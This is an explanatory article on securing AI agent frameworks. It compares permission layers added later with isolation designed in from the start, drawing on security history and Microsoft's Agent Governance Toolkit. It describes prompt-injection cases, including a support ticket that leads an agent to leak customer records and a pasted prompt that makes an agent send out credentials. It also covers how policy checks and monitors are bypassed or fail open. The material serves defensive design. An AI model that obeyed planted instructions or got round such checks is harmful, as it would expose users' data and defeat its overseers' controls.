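# Add-on permission layers versus security designed into agent frameworks

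## What an agent framework does and where permission checks can sit

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task ends. The agent framework is the software around the model. It passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. Some frameworks, such as LangChain and CrewAI, are kits that developers use to build their own agents. Others are finished products, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps.

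Many frameworks came out with weak or optional limits on those actions. People who want firmer limits can add a permission layer, which is software that checks each requested action against written rules before the action runs, or switch to a framework whose developers planned for isolation and separate privileges from the start. Arguments about these two options often confuse when a control was added with which program enforces it and whether the agent can reach that program. These vary independently, so a control added later can be further from the agent's reach than one built in from the start.

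### The agent loop

Published agent designs differ a good deal in detail, but *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) fits them to one short algorithm. The framework first turns the user's request into a context, C, which is the text the model will read. In each round, the agent takes an action a on the context and obtains an output, y = a(C). An update a′ then adds that output to the context, so the next round starts from a′(C, y). (The full notation also includes the goal and the tool.) This repeats until a stopping condition holds, and the agent then returns its answer. An action can be a step of reasoning, a reflection on earlier steps or the use of a tool, and only the use of a tool reaches anything outside the loop.

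For example, an online shop might have a support assistant whose rules let it read the customer database and post to Slack, the staff's chat service. A customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. The framework adds this message to the context, next to the shop's standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt. The model then writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool, `read_database`, and gives an order number. The call is only a request until the framework acts on it. The framework parses the call, runs the query with the shop's database credentials and adds the rows to the context. The model reads the rows and writes a second tool call, `send_slack_message`, with a message asking the warehouse to trace the parcel. The framework posts the message, the model drafts a reply to the customer, and the loop stops.

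Most permission checks run after the model writes a tool call and before the framework acts on it. The general algorithm has no step for such a check. Zhao and colleagues treat mandatory approval and interruption as outside constraints that the agent cannot bypass. That is a fair way to keep an algorithm short, but a real framework has such constraints only if its developers built them in.

In the update step, the framework adds whatever a tool returns to the context, which determines the agent's next action. A stranger who can put text in a database row, web page or support ticket that the agent reads can therefore influence what it does next.

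Two permissions that look harmless separately can together allow a leak. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives an example for the Agent Governance Toolkit, the company's open-source permission layer. If the written policy permits one tool that reads the customer list and another that posts to a public channel, an agent can post the list there without breaking any rule.

### Prompt injection and borrowed authority

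An agent might leak the list by mistake, but a deliberate attack is more worrying. Suppose an attacker files a support ticket about a late parcel and adds a paragraph telling the assistant to fetch all customer records and post them, "for the audit", in a channel that outside contractors can read. In prompt injection attacks like this one, text in a web page, email or file gets the model to follow an outsider's instructions.

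The name "prompt injection" suggests a similarity to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can mark the contents of a form as data and the engine will never execute them. A language model doesn't make this distinction. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the shop's instructions and the attacker's paragraph. Developers can train a model to favour the shop's instructions, or mark the untrusted text. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but he doubts that anything will reduce the risk to zero.

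He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them. The attacker in the example has no database account and doesn't need one, because the assistant has one.

How much the attacker gains then depends on the agent's authority, which is broad by default. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe current programming agents as running whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority. (Ring 0 is the processor mode that an operating system reserves for itself.) They looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a true equivalent; 65 were missing, most of them protections. Microsoft similarly likens most agent frameworks to a computer on which every process runs as root, the administrator account with unrestricted access.

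Ordinary access rules do little to limit this authority. Huang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, points out that an agent with legitimate access to a customer database may need only one customer's record, but a role-based rule will usually also let it export the whole table.

Models have become much harder to fool, so permission checks may eventually matter less. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when OpenAI's automated red-teaming tool entered attacks directly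 into the chat, but more often when attacks came through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach the shop. An attacker could also make far more than fifteen attempts through a public support inbox.

Resisting instructions from strangers doesn't help when the instruction comes from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a ready-made prompt into Claude Code. The prompt's routine set-up steps included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the legitimate user had entered the prompt.

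### Where a limit can sit

A developer can put a limit in the model's instructions, in a hook inside the framework, in a separate gateway, in the operating system, or in the design of the loop itself. How well the limit works in each place depends on what information reaches it and who can alter it.

A rule in the system prompt ("never post customer data outside the company") is easy to add, and the model can apply it with more context than any other check has. The model reads the entire conversation, so it may well recognise that a list of every customer does not belong in a public channel, whatever the tool is called. But the attacker's paragraph is in the same context as the rule, and anyone whose text reaches the model can try to persuade it to ignore the rule. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon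 Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body. Under their guidance, the shop would use its existing access system to restrict the database query to what the current user may see, before any rows reach the model. Anthropic groups training and classifiers with prompts, as measures that influence what an agent tends to do without limiting what it can do.

A hook is a point at which the framework lets outside code run, such as just before a tool call. The code receives the tool's name and arguments as structured data, so a rule can allow `send_slack_message` to post to the warehouse channel and nowhere else. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) explains that the toolkit uses hooks to attach to frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI. This is in-process enforcement, because the check runs inside the same program as the agent. Any code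 the agent manages to run in that program can interfere with the check, and so can anyone who controls the program's settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers showed Anthropic an example of the settings problem in Claude Code. It read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so an attacker could publish a code repository whose settings defined a hook that ran as soon as a developer opened the project. The check can also fail through carelessness. Microsoft warns that its toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy, while the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed".

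A permission check can run in a gateway, a separate program that tool calls or network requests must pass through. Only the gateway's operator can change the rules, so the agent cannot rewrite them. However, the gateway receives each request without the history behind it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, had a proxy that allowed traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own programming interface. An outsider reported that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key for that interface. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, and the proxy approved the traffic because the address was on the list. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that also checks whose key the request carries. The new proxy had to run inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could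 not distinguish Cowork requests from those of other customers.

The operating system, or a virtual machine, can confine the whole program in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, network and processes it can reach. Anthropic's developer documentation ranks the options from a light sandbox to full virtual machines, with more overhead as the isolation gets stronger. The agent runs inside the boundary, so it can alter the boundary only by breaking out of the kernel or hypervisor, or by getting a privileged helper outside to make an exception. Anthropic concluded that only this kind of limit would have worked in the credentials exercise, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request, whatever the reason for it. The kernel has no information about customers or channels, so it can't distinguish a parcel enquiry from a stolen customer list when both are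 sent to Slack as encrypted traffic.

The remaining place is the loop itself. A developer can design it so that untrusted text cannot determine which privileged actions the agent takes. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this approach. David C passes on a simple version from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. Under a strict version of this rule, the shop's assistant could look up only the ticket-writer's own orders. The loop now tracks where text came from, information that the hook, the gateway and the kernel normally lack, and there is no setting for an attacker to change at run time. The framework's developers can still make mistakes, and the assistant would lose the useful step of posting in the warehouse channel, because a customer has no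 right to post there. The shop's assistant also breaks a coarser rule suggested by Rittenhouse and Johnson, that no one component should combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

### A yardstick from 1972

One standard for judging checks like these comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, even though one of them might be hostile and able to write programs. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking.

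1. It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the check, its verdicts mean nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
3. It must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two hold.

Security engineers call the second property complete mediation. For an agent it means that every action with an outside effect passes through the check.

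Anderson applied the requirements to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, as a reference monitor would, but this check was suspended while the operating system handled input or output for the program. The operating system could not meet the requirements as the monitor either, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

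Li and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on agents, using Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Access checks sat in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell, the tool for running commands. This is a failure of complete mediation, which a better check inside the file tool would not fix. Li and colleagues judge that a rule in the prompt meets none of the three requirements. A hook can provide complete mediation if every tool call triggers it, but it is hard to protect from tampering while it shares a process with code the agent can influence. Gateways and sandboxes are better protected from tampering. The problem with a gateway is usually mediation, since the agent may have another way out to the network. The problem with a sandbox is usually size, since its decisions depend on a whole kernel or hypervisor.

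The three requirements test whether a check enforces its rules, not whether the rules are good. Anderson drew permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. The shop assistant's row has "read" under the customer database and "write" under the Slack channel. A monitor that met all three requirements would look up each action, find it in the table and allow the leak. Microsoft acknowledges this gap and says it is working on policies that evaluate sequences of actions.

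### The case against add-on checks and the case for them

Huang, who wrote his framework for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, thinks that adding runtime checks to a trusting design makes its security depend on the checks being perfect, "and the checks are never perfect". He wants the architecture to make forbidden actions impossible to express, with an interface that accepts only calls carrying a token for the current task. Getting around the rule would then require breaking the structure, whereas an add-on fails as soon as somebody forgets a check. Cohen (2026), in *Don't trust AI agents*, reaches a similar conclusion from practice. He built NanoClaw, a small alternative to OpenClaw, on the assumption that an agent may be malicious, so each agent runs in its own container (an isolated environment that the operating system enforces). He argues that allowlists and confirmation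 prompts inside the application will eventually fail against such an agent. He also shares Anderson's concern with size. OpenClaw has about 400,000 lines of code and NanoClaw about 3,000, though the NanoClaw figure excludes the Anthropic software kit and the container system it relies on.

The case for add-on layers is that companies' agents already run on existing frameworks, and a design they might adopt next year doesn't protect them today. Microsoft wrote its toolkit to plug into each framework's own extension points so that companies don't have to rewrite their agents. Rittenhouse and Johnson also address companies with agents already running or in development, and they call default-deny at the tool call (refusing whatever no rule expressly allows) the most critical pattern. Such a check still works when the model misbehaves or the prompt is poisoned. Help Net Security cites a McKinsey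 estimate that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% have governance for it. If that is roughly right, most of the exposure is in existing systems that companies won't rebuild soon.

I̶t̶ is easy to overstate the distance between them.

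## What earlier attempts to add security to finished systems showed

The history of computing offers mixed evidence on whether security can be added to a finished system. Supporters of redesign cite a long record of added controls that attackers got around. Supporters of add-on layers can cite Linux and Firefox, which gained strong controls years after their first releases. Java's Security Manager, one of the best-known failures, was part of the platform from the first version.

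### The 1972 argument against patching

The classic argument against adding security later comes from the Air Force study that introduced the reference monitor. Anderson wrote that unless designers build security in from the start, there is "little chance" of achieving it by retrofit. His main reason was that nobody had a model of where an operating system needed checks, so nobody could tell when the repairs were finished. Test attacks couldn't settle the matter either, since a better attacker might succeed where the test failed.

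In one example, the user and the manufacturer of a large commercial system made more than 250 changes to it after a successful test break-in. The changes and testing took 10 to 15 person-years. A second test attack succeeded in less than one person-week.

Anderson then estimated what four approaches would cost the owner of a system and an attacker.

| Approach | Cost to the owner | Cost of a break-in |
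|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rewrite everything | $10 million | "blocked" |

These figures are rough (Anderson's text puts the upper bound in the third row at $200,000). They come from a panel that was asking for research money, and nobody had yet built the system in the last row. Anderson called patching "futile" for the Air Force's purpose, but he explicitly distinguished it from selective rewriting, the option in the third row. By his estimates, rewriting selected parts costs three to five times as much as patching and makes a break-in at least twelve times as expensive.

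The study also describes two large software packages that resembled a modern permission layer. Air Force commands had written them to sit between application programs and the operating system. Anderson judged that they gave some security among well-meaning users but little protection against a hostile programmer, and that they used a great deal of storage and running time. But where users could only run a fixed set of transactions, he thought it feasible to add a checking program on top of an existing system, provided nobody had hidden a trap door in the software underneath. By that reasoning, a support assistant with two fixed tools is a better candidate for an added check than a programming agent with a shell.

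### Eight principles from 1975

Three years later no complete method existed for building a large system without security flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, offered principles drawn from experience instead:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the protection code small and simple. Ordinary use doesn't reveal unwanted access paths, so people have to find them by inspection.
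- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access, as Anderson also required.
- Open design: don't depend on attackers being ignorant of how the protection works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- Least privilege: give each program and user only what the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
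- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy enough that people routinely use it correctly.

These principles apply whenever a control is added, but some are much easier to add late than others. An administrator can remove privileges from a finished system in an afternoon, but simplicity and complete mediation depend on how the existing code is organised. Those two have also done worse in practice generally. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counts least privilege and separation of privilege among the staples of the profession and finds that simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive".

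Saltzer and Schroeder observed that even systems built with security as an important objective had flaws that let users get around the intended limits.

### System-call wrappers

A program must ask the operating system's kernel to open a file or use the network, and each such request is a system call. In the 1990s researchers began to wrap these calls in separate code that could inspect a request and refuse it. According to MIT's *Lecture 7* (2025), the original motivation was a document viewer called Ghostscript. Web browsers passed it downloaded documents in a format that could contain commands to read and write other files or start programs. A stranger who wrote such a document could use the reader's authority, much as someone who plants instructions in a support ticket can use an agent's.

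Wrappers were appealing because they required no change to the program or to the kernel's own code. The simplest kind replaced the standard library that programs normally use to reach the kernel. It was fast and easy to write, but a program can skip the library and call the kernel directly. Jain and Sekar, in *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, concluded that the approach is unsuitable for security. Other designers put the interception in the kernel, where the confined program could not alter or skip it.

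In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) reported the mistakes he and his colleagues had made over several versions of their wrapper-based sandbox. The sandbox had to predict how the kernel would handle each request, including which file a name would refer to, and its predictions were sometimes wrong. Programs could also reach some resources by indirect routes that the sandbox's rules didn't cover. Refusing a request could itself do harm, because a program that was refused permission to drop its privileges might keep running with them.

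Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, showed a more basic problem, which is that a program can change a request after the wrapper has approved it. When a program asks to open a file, it passes the kernel an address in the program's own memory where the name is stored. The wrapper reads the name there and approves it, and the kernel then reads the name again from the same address. If another part of the program changes the name between the two reads, the kernel opens a file that the wrapper never approved, and the audit log may record the harmless name. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. Watson demonstrated the attack against three wrapper systems and noted that commercial anti-virus software widely used system call wrappers despite earlier warnings.

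Dionysiou's *Clair Obscur* describes system call interposition as still widely used for tracing and modifying programs. For security, Linux kept a narrower form called seccomp, whose filters examine a call's number and the raw values passed with it, but not the memory those values point to. This closes the gap between check and use, but it also means a filter cannot distinguish one file name from another.

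### Linux Security Modules and SELinux

Edge reported in *Exploiting races in system call wrappers* (2007) that well-behaved Linux security software was not vulnerable to Watson's attacks. By then Linux had an official alternative to such wrappers, which was also a retrofit.

Linux was almost ten years old when the US National Security Agency released SELinux, a set of kernel changes for enforcing mandatory access rules, at the end of 2000. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, didn't want to commit the kernel to one security design and asked for a general interface. This became Linux Security Modules, a set of hooks throughout the kernel that was included in the stable release in December 2003. Each hook runs just before the kernel acts on an internal object, such as an open file. By then the kernel has normally copied the request into its own memory and worked out which object it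 concerns, so the hook can pass the object itself to the security module, and the confined program can't substitute a different name.

Developers who place hooks by hand throughout a large kernel may miss some places that need them. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) looked for such gaps with a tool that analyses source code without running it. They labelled each sensitive kernel object "unchecked" until it passed through a hook, which changed the label to "checked". They also marked the operations that should accept only checked objects, and the tool reported every path by which an unchecked object could reach one. They found several potential vulnerabilities and showed that one was exploitable. In the file-locking code, the kernel looked up a file, ran the hook on it, and then looked the file up again before acting. This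 was the same kind of gap as Watson's, though the framework's design should have prevented it. Unlike in Watson's case, developers could repair it by passing the checked object along.

Gaps also appeared later as the kernel changed. In 2006, developers found that two calls for reading and writing several blocks of data at once lacked the permission hook that the ordinary read and write calls had. Developers of a retrofitted system therefore need to keep checking that mediation is complete, because contributors who may not have security in mind keep adding code.

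The rules caused more trouble for ordinary users than the hooks did. Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, included SELinux in a 2004 release but left it off by default because the strict policy interfered with too many programs. The next release turned it on with a "targeted" policy that confined about a dozen network services and left most other software alone. Android also introduced SELinux gradually, starting in 2013 with a mode that only logged violations and reaching full enforcement in late 2014. SELinux now protects a very large number of devices, but getting there took more than a decade and meant scaling back the original goals.

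### Java's Security Manager

OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal by Java's maintainers to withdraw the Security Manager, traces it to Java 1.0, though people sometimes cite it as another failed add-on. It was first used to confine applets, small programs that a browser downloaded from websites. Java then had only eight core packages, so it was practical to have each sensitive operation call the Security Manager before going ahead. Applets were allowed to do very little, while local code was unrestricted.

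The later, more ambitious extension, introduced in Java 1.2, let the Security Manager treat all code as untrusted and require an administrator to grant each permission. Before an operation such as opening a file, it checked the permissions of all the code in the chain of calls that led to the request. If an application called a library that called another library, all three needed the permission, unless one of them had explicitly asserted its own privileges, which exempted its callers from the check. Even getting the local time could involve reading a time-zone file, so the time library had to assert its own privileges for callers that weren't allowed to read files.

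By 2024, more than 1,000 methods in the Java libraries had to check permissions and more than 1,200 had to raise their own permissions, according to *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024). The maintainers reviewed every change to these methods for its effect on permissions and kept about 4,000 tests. Hardly anyone benefited from this work. The Security Manager was off by default for programs started from the command line, partly because it slowed them down. Few applications enabled it, and most of those granted their code every permission. Few developers could work out which permissions their code and its libraries needed. According to OpenJDK, some permissions also allowed a series of individually safe operations with an unsafe overall effect, much like the customer-list leak.

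The threats had also changed. Browsers no longer ran applets, and the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list, many of which involve malicious data instead of malicious code. Java's maintainers deprecated the Security Manager in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24. They recommend isolating the entire Java process with containers, hypervisors or operating system mechanisms.

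*Discuss JEP 411*, a campaign site, objected that the plan would take away a means of removing powers an application doesn't need and offered no replacement. Firmstone, in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, also defended the Security Manager on grounds of least privilege. They have a point, because the Security Manager could give one library fewer permissions than another in the same program, whereas a container limits the whole process. But developers rarely used this ability, and Mullan and Buckley report hardly any discussion of the warnings that Java began to issue in 2021. The withdrawal shows that a built-in control can take too much work to maintain and be too hard to use. It is weaker evidence of how well the control would have resisted attack if someone had configured it carefully.

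### Firefox and Chrome

Browsers offer something closer to a direct comparison, because two products with the same job reached a similar design from different starting points.

When Google released Chrome in 2008, the browser ran the code that interprets web pages in a sandboxed process with very little access to the user's files. A separate, more privileged process carried out selected operations for it. An attacker who took over the page-interpreting code still had to break out of the sandbox to reach the rest of the computer. Firefox ran pages and the browser's own interface in one process. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, started to separate them in 2009, put the desktop work on hold in 2011, and began shipping the result to ordinary users in August 2016. Mozilla strengthened Firefox's sandbox over later releases.

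The change broke older Firefox extensions that relied on direct access to both web pages and the browser's internals, which now ran in separate processes. Mozilla wrote compatibility code to keep many of them working, but in November 2017 it dropped the old extension system, partly because of this problem, and some popular extensions never came back. The retrofit worked, but Firefox users waited about eight years longer than Chrome users for this protection.

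Chrome, like Firefox, had to add protection between websites to a finished browser, despite its early start on security. Its 2008 design mainly protected the user's computer from web pages and did less to protect one website's data from another, since pages from different sites could share a process. Google spent years on a stricter separation called Site Isolation, which it turned on for nearly all desktop users in 2018 and which increased memory use by roughly 10%. Firefox began rolling out its own version in 2021.

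### What separates the successes from the failures

The date a security mechanism was introduced is a poor predictor of whether it lasted. Linux Security Modules and Firefox's separate processes were added late and lasted, while the Security Manager was there from the start and its maintainers removed it. Whether enforcement is outside the program's reach is a better predictor, since it favours Firefox's processes over library wrappers. But it isn't sufficient, because the wrappers that Watson defeated ran in the kernel.

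Those wrappers approved a name, but by the time the kernel used it, the name could refer to something the wrapper had not checked. Linux fixed this by moving the check next to the action, which outsiders could not do without changing the kernel. In both successful retrofits, unlike with the wrappers, the people responsible for the underlying system accepted the change and kept maintaining it. The comparable question for an agent framework is whether its developers treat the hook before a tool call as a security boundary or as a convenience that the next release may bypass.

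Java's security had its maintainers' support, but most users found the rules too hard to use. SELinux nearly had the same problem but avoided it by confining fewer programs. Browser users never had to write a policy.

However, these are a few famous cases, explained after their outcomes were known. There are about as many explanatory features as cases, so almost any explanation would fit. The successful retrofits also had large organisations behind them and many years to mature, whereas a small team's abandoned security add-on would probably leave no literature. "Success" here means that people still use the control, which is a weaker standard than a measured fall in successful attacks. One surviving retrofit refutes the claim that security added late never works, but hand-picked examples cannot show how often it works, however many there are.

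The successes also do not refute Anderson's stricter claim. He wanted a system that a hostile user with full programming ability provably could not penetrate. Neither Linux nor Firefox meets that standard, and both still receive regular fixes for serious vulnerabilities. They belong in the third row of his table, where rewriting selected parts makes a break-in much harder but still possible. An owner of an existing agent framework might reasonably accept that, provided the added control is more than another round of patches.

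## Adding a permission layer to a framework already in use

A team that already runs agents can often add a permission check without changing the framework's source code, because many frameworks let outside code run at set points in the agent loop. The team has to find a point that tool calls pass through, convert each call to a form it can check against rules, and decide what happens when the rules forbid a call or don't cover it.

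### One call from request to log

Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants its support assistant to post only in the warehouse channel. The attacker's ticket has already caused the model to read the customer records and write a call to `send_slack_message` that would post them in a channel for outside contractors.

The developer first needs a hook that runs before the tool does. AI Agent Assembly, another project for governing agents, documents two common ways to get one. If the framework has a callback system, as LangChain does, the developer can register a handler with it. The framework's maintainers support this method, so it tends to keep working after updates, but the handler receives only the events that the framework emits. The developer can also wrap a public method, such as the one that runs a tool in CrewAI, so that the check runs before the original method. This works on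 any framework with a public entry point, though an update that moves tool execution elsewhere would leave the wrapper on a method that is no longer called. Either way, the hook must be able to stop the call, because a handler that only receives a notification can record the leak but can't prevent it.

An adapter, the code that connects the framework to the rules, then puts the call into a standard form. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), the draft specification for the rule evaluator in the Agent Governance Toolkit, gives each request five fields. The shop's call might look like this:

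```
tool_name:  send_slack_message
arguments:  channel: contractor-updates
            text: "Customer list for the audit: ..."
call_id:    ticket-4471-2
agent_id:   support-assistant
metadata:   none
```

This record does not show that the text came from the customer database or that a stranger's ticket prompted the call. The adapter could add those facts to the metadata only if the framework had tracked them.

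The evaluator now tests the call against the rules. In Microsoft's format, a rule has a condition (a field, an operator and a value), an action and a priority. The shop could write a rule that denies any call whose `arguments.channel` is not `warehouse`. The evaluator sorts the rules by priority and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it queries any external policy engines the team has connected, and if they return no decision, it applies a default action. Here the channel is `contractor-updates`, so the rule matches and the evaluator denies the call.

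This rule depends on an exact field name. Under the specification, a condition on a missing field counts as false and raises no error, so the rule doesn't affect `read_database`, which has no channel. But if an update to the Slack tool renames the field to `channel_id`, the rule stops matching anything, and the default action, which is "allow" unless someone has changed it, lets the customer list through. A safer version sets the default to "deny" and has rules that allow database queries and posts to the warehouse channel. After the same update, the assistant could not post at all, and the warehouse staff would probably notice the same day.

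The framework then has to act on the verdict. If the verdict is a refusal, the framework skips the tool and can return the reason to the model, which may try something else. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an integration for another agent framework in which a rule can also "steer" the agent with guidance instead of blocking it. If the verdict is to escalate, the framework holds the call until a person answers. An example in *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a Microsoft post on the toolkit's design, requires two people to approve a deletion within 30 minutes. Developers need to check that their adapter can wait for an answer. In the draft specification, the default tool-call check refuses every call when a team turns on the human-approval setting, so other code has to ask someone and resume the task.

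Each verdict also produces a log entry with the policy, the rule, the action, the time and a snapshot of the context. For the shop's call, that snapshot could include the whole customer list, so the log entry may need protecting even though the leak was prevented. An entry marked "allow" doesn't prove that the action worked. Microsoft's April 2026 description of the toolkit includes execution outcomes among the things it logs. But according to Microsoft's page on known limitations, the log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit permitted it, without verifying the result in the outside world.

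Finally, the developer has to decide what happens when the check itself fails. Microsoft's draft requires the evaluator to deny the action after any unhandled exception, but it is less clear about external policy engines. Under one clause, the evaluator skips an engine that returns an error, tries the next one and eventually applies the default action. A later clause requires denial after errors in communicating with these engines. An implementer could reconcile the two by distinguishing an error that the engine reports from one that crashes the evaluator. But then a call could go through after an engine reported its own timeout, even though a crashed engine would block it. A team that uses an external engine should disconnect it in a test and see whether the agent can still act.

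### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the toolkit in April 2026 with seven packages. Agent OS contains the policy engine, and other packages handle tasks such as identity for agents that exchange messages, reliability monitoring and emergency shutdown. A team can install the policy engine without the rest.

The extension points Microsoft lists for the toolkit include LangChain's callback handlers, CrewAI's task decorators, the plugin system in Google's Agent Development Kit and the middleware pipeline in Microsoft's own Agent Framework. The steps are much the same for each. According to Microsoft's integration tutorial, the developer creates a policy and a "kernel" (the object that runs the checks), wraps the framework's object and then uses the wrapped object as normal. The agent's prompts and tools don't change. The checks apply only to calls made through the wrapped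 object, so if another part of the application still uses the original, those calls go unchecked.

The adapters can also apply simpler limits without a policy file. They check whether the tool is on an allowed list, whether the arguments match a blocked pattern and whether the agent has used up its calls (ten by default). An empty allowed list permits every tool. In the shop, a pattern for email addresses would catch a customer list in plain text, but not one the model had encoded. The toolkit also has a classifier that, according to mosiddi, helps detect dangerous goals such as data theft, regardless of wording. This could catch attacks that no pattern covers, but a classifier is harder to predict and test than a rule about a channel name. According to the post, teams must review and adapt the sample rules before using them in production.

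Permission checks are rarely slow enough to justify leaving them out. Microsoft reports that evaluating the policy takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, which is the only overhead for a single agent in a single process. Governed messages between agents in a distributed system take 5 to 50 milliseconds, because the toolkit also verifies a signature (1 to 3 milliseconds), looks up a trust score (less than 1) and sends data over the network (1 to 10). Two agents that have not communicated before also need a handshake, which takes 10 to 50 milliseconds. The other steps add up to about 14 milliseconds at most, so the upper part of the range mainly reflects the handshake. All these figures come from Microsoft and exclude the time a person takes to approve an action.

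There is less evidence on how well the toolkit protects agents. Microsoft tested agents whose only protection was safety instructions in the prompt. It used 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and more than a quarter of the adversarial ones succeeded. That is a good reason to put a check outside the prompt, but it doesn't measure how often attackers get past the toolkit. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's review, reports that an independent red team published 15 ways to bypass it while approving of the architecture in principle. Rubinlake could not cite any production deployments, and recommends a limited trial on one non-critical agent.

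The toolkit's optional trust scores are poorly suited to defending against prompt injection. Each agent's score runs from 0 to 1,000, falls when the agent breaks rules and can recover with good behaviour. In the default setup mosiddi describes, an agent with a score of at least 900 has full system access and can modify policies. Past behaviour is a reasonable guide to whether an agent is unreliable or badly configured, but a poor guide to what it will do after reading a malicious ticket. The shop's assistant could handle parcels correctly for a year and then follow the attacker's instructions on its next task. Teams can change the thresholds, and no score should let an agent that reads strangers' text edit its own rules.

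### What the toolkit does not cover

Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware and recommends operating-system and network isolation beneath it. Isolation is most clearly needed when the adapter runs in the agent's own process. Microsoft warns in the draft specification that a compromised agent could tamper with the context that the rules test. Hostile code in the shop assistant's process could report the channel as `warehouse` and send the message somewhere else. In Watson's similar attack on system-call wrappers, the kernel acted on a different file name from the one the wrapper had approved. For high-security systems, Microsoft recommends evaluating the policy in a separate process or signing the context fields.

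A separate process would not have stopped the customer-list leak in Microsoft's example, because the toolkit doesn't link individually allowed actions. It also doesn't track what an agent has read or which credentials it still holds. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent keeps an email token after the task that needed it, and an attacker who takes over during the next task can use it. Microsoft suggests caps on the number of calls, patterns that detect personal data and short-lived credentials. These reduce the damage, but the evaluator still can't tell where a piece of text came from. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, find the same weakness across the research literature, where many defences protect one component although attacks can move from input to tools to stored state.

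The toolkit deliberately allows everything until someone loads a policy, as the May 2026 specification requires of every implementation. In its launch post, Microsoft argued that security should be the default because "optional security tends to go unadopted". Allowing everything by default fits poorly with that argument, but it lets a team install the toolkit without breaking a working agent.

A policy file can also be present but have no effect. Microsoft gives the example of a typo that silently disables all the deny rules. Judging by the specification, misspelling the heading `rules` could do this, because the list of rules is optional and the loader ignores fields it doesn't recognise. The file could then load as a valid policy with no rules and a default of "allow". Teams can guard against this by using the toolkit's strict mode, which denies anything without an explicit rule, and by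 running `agt audit` to check which policies have loaded.

Later releases have not clearly changed these behaviours. Rubinlake lists additions up to version 4.1.0, such as rules that depend on time or cost, and still reports the inability to link actions as a documented limit. Version 5.0 replaces the policy layer with a new component, the Agent Control Specification. Microsoft says this component refuses an action if it fails to process a policy, but a missing policy might not count as a failure, so it is unclear whether version 5.0 refuses actions when no policy is loaded. A team can test this by starting an agent with an empty policy folder and asking it to do something harmless.

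### The Agent Control Specification

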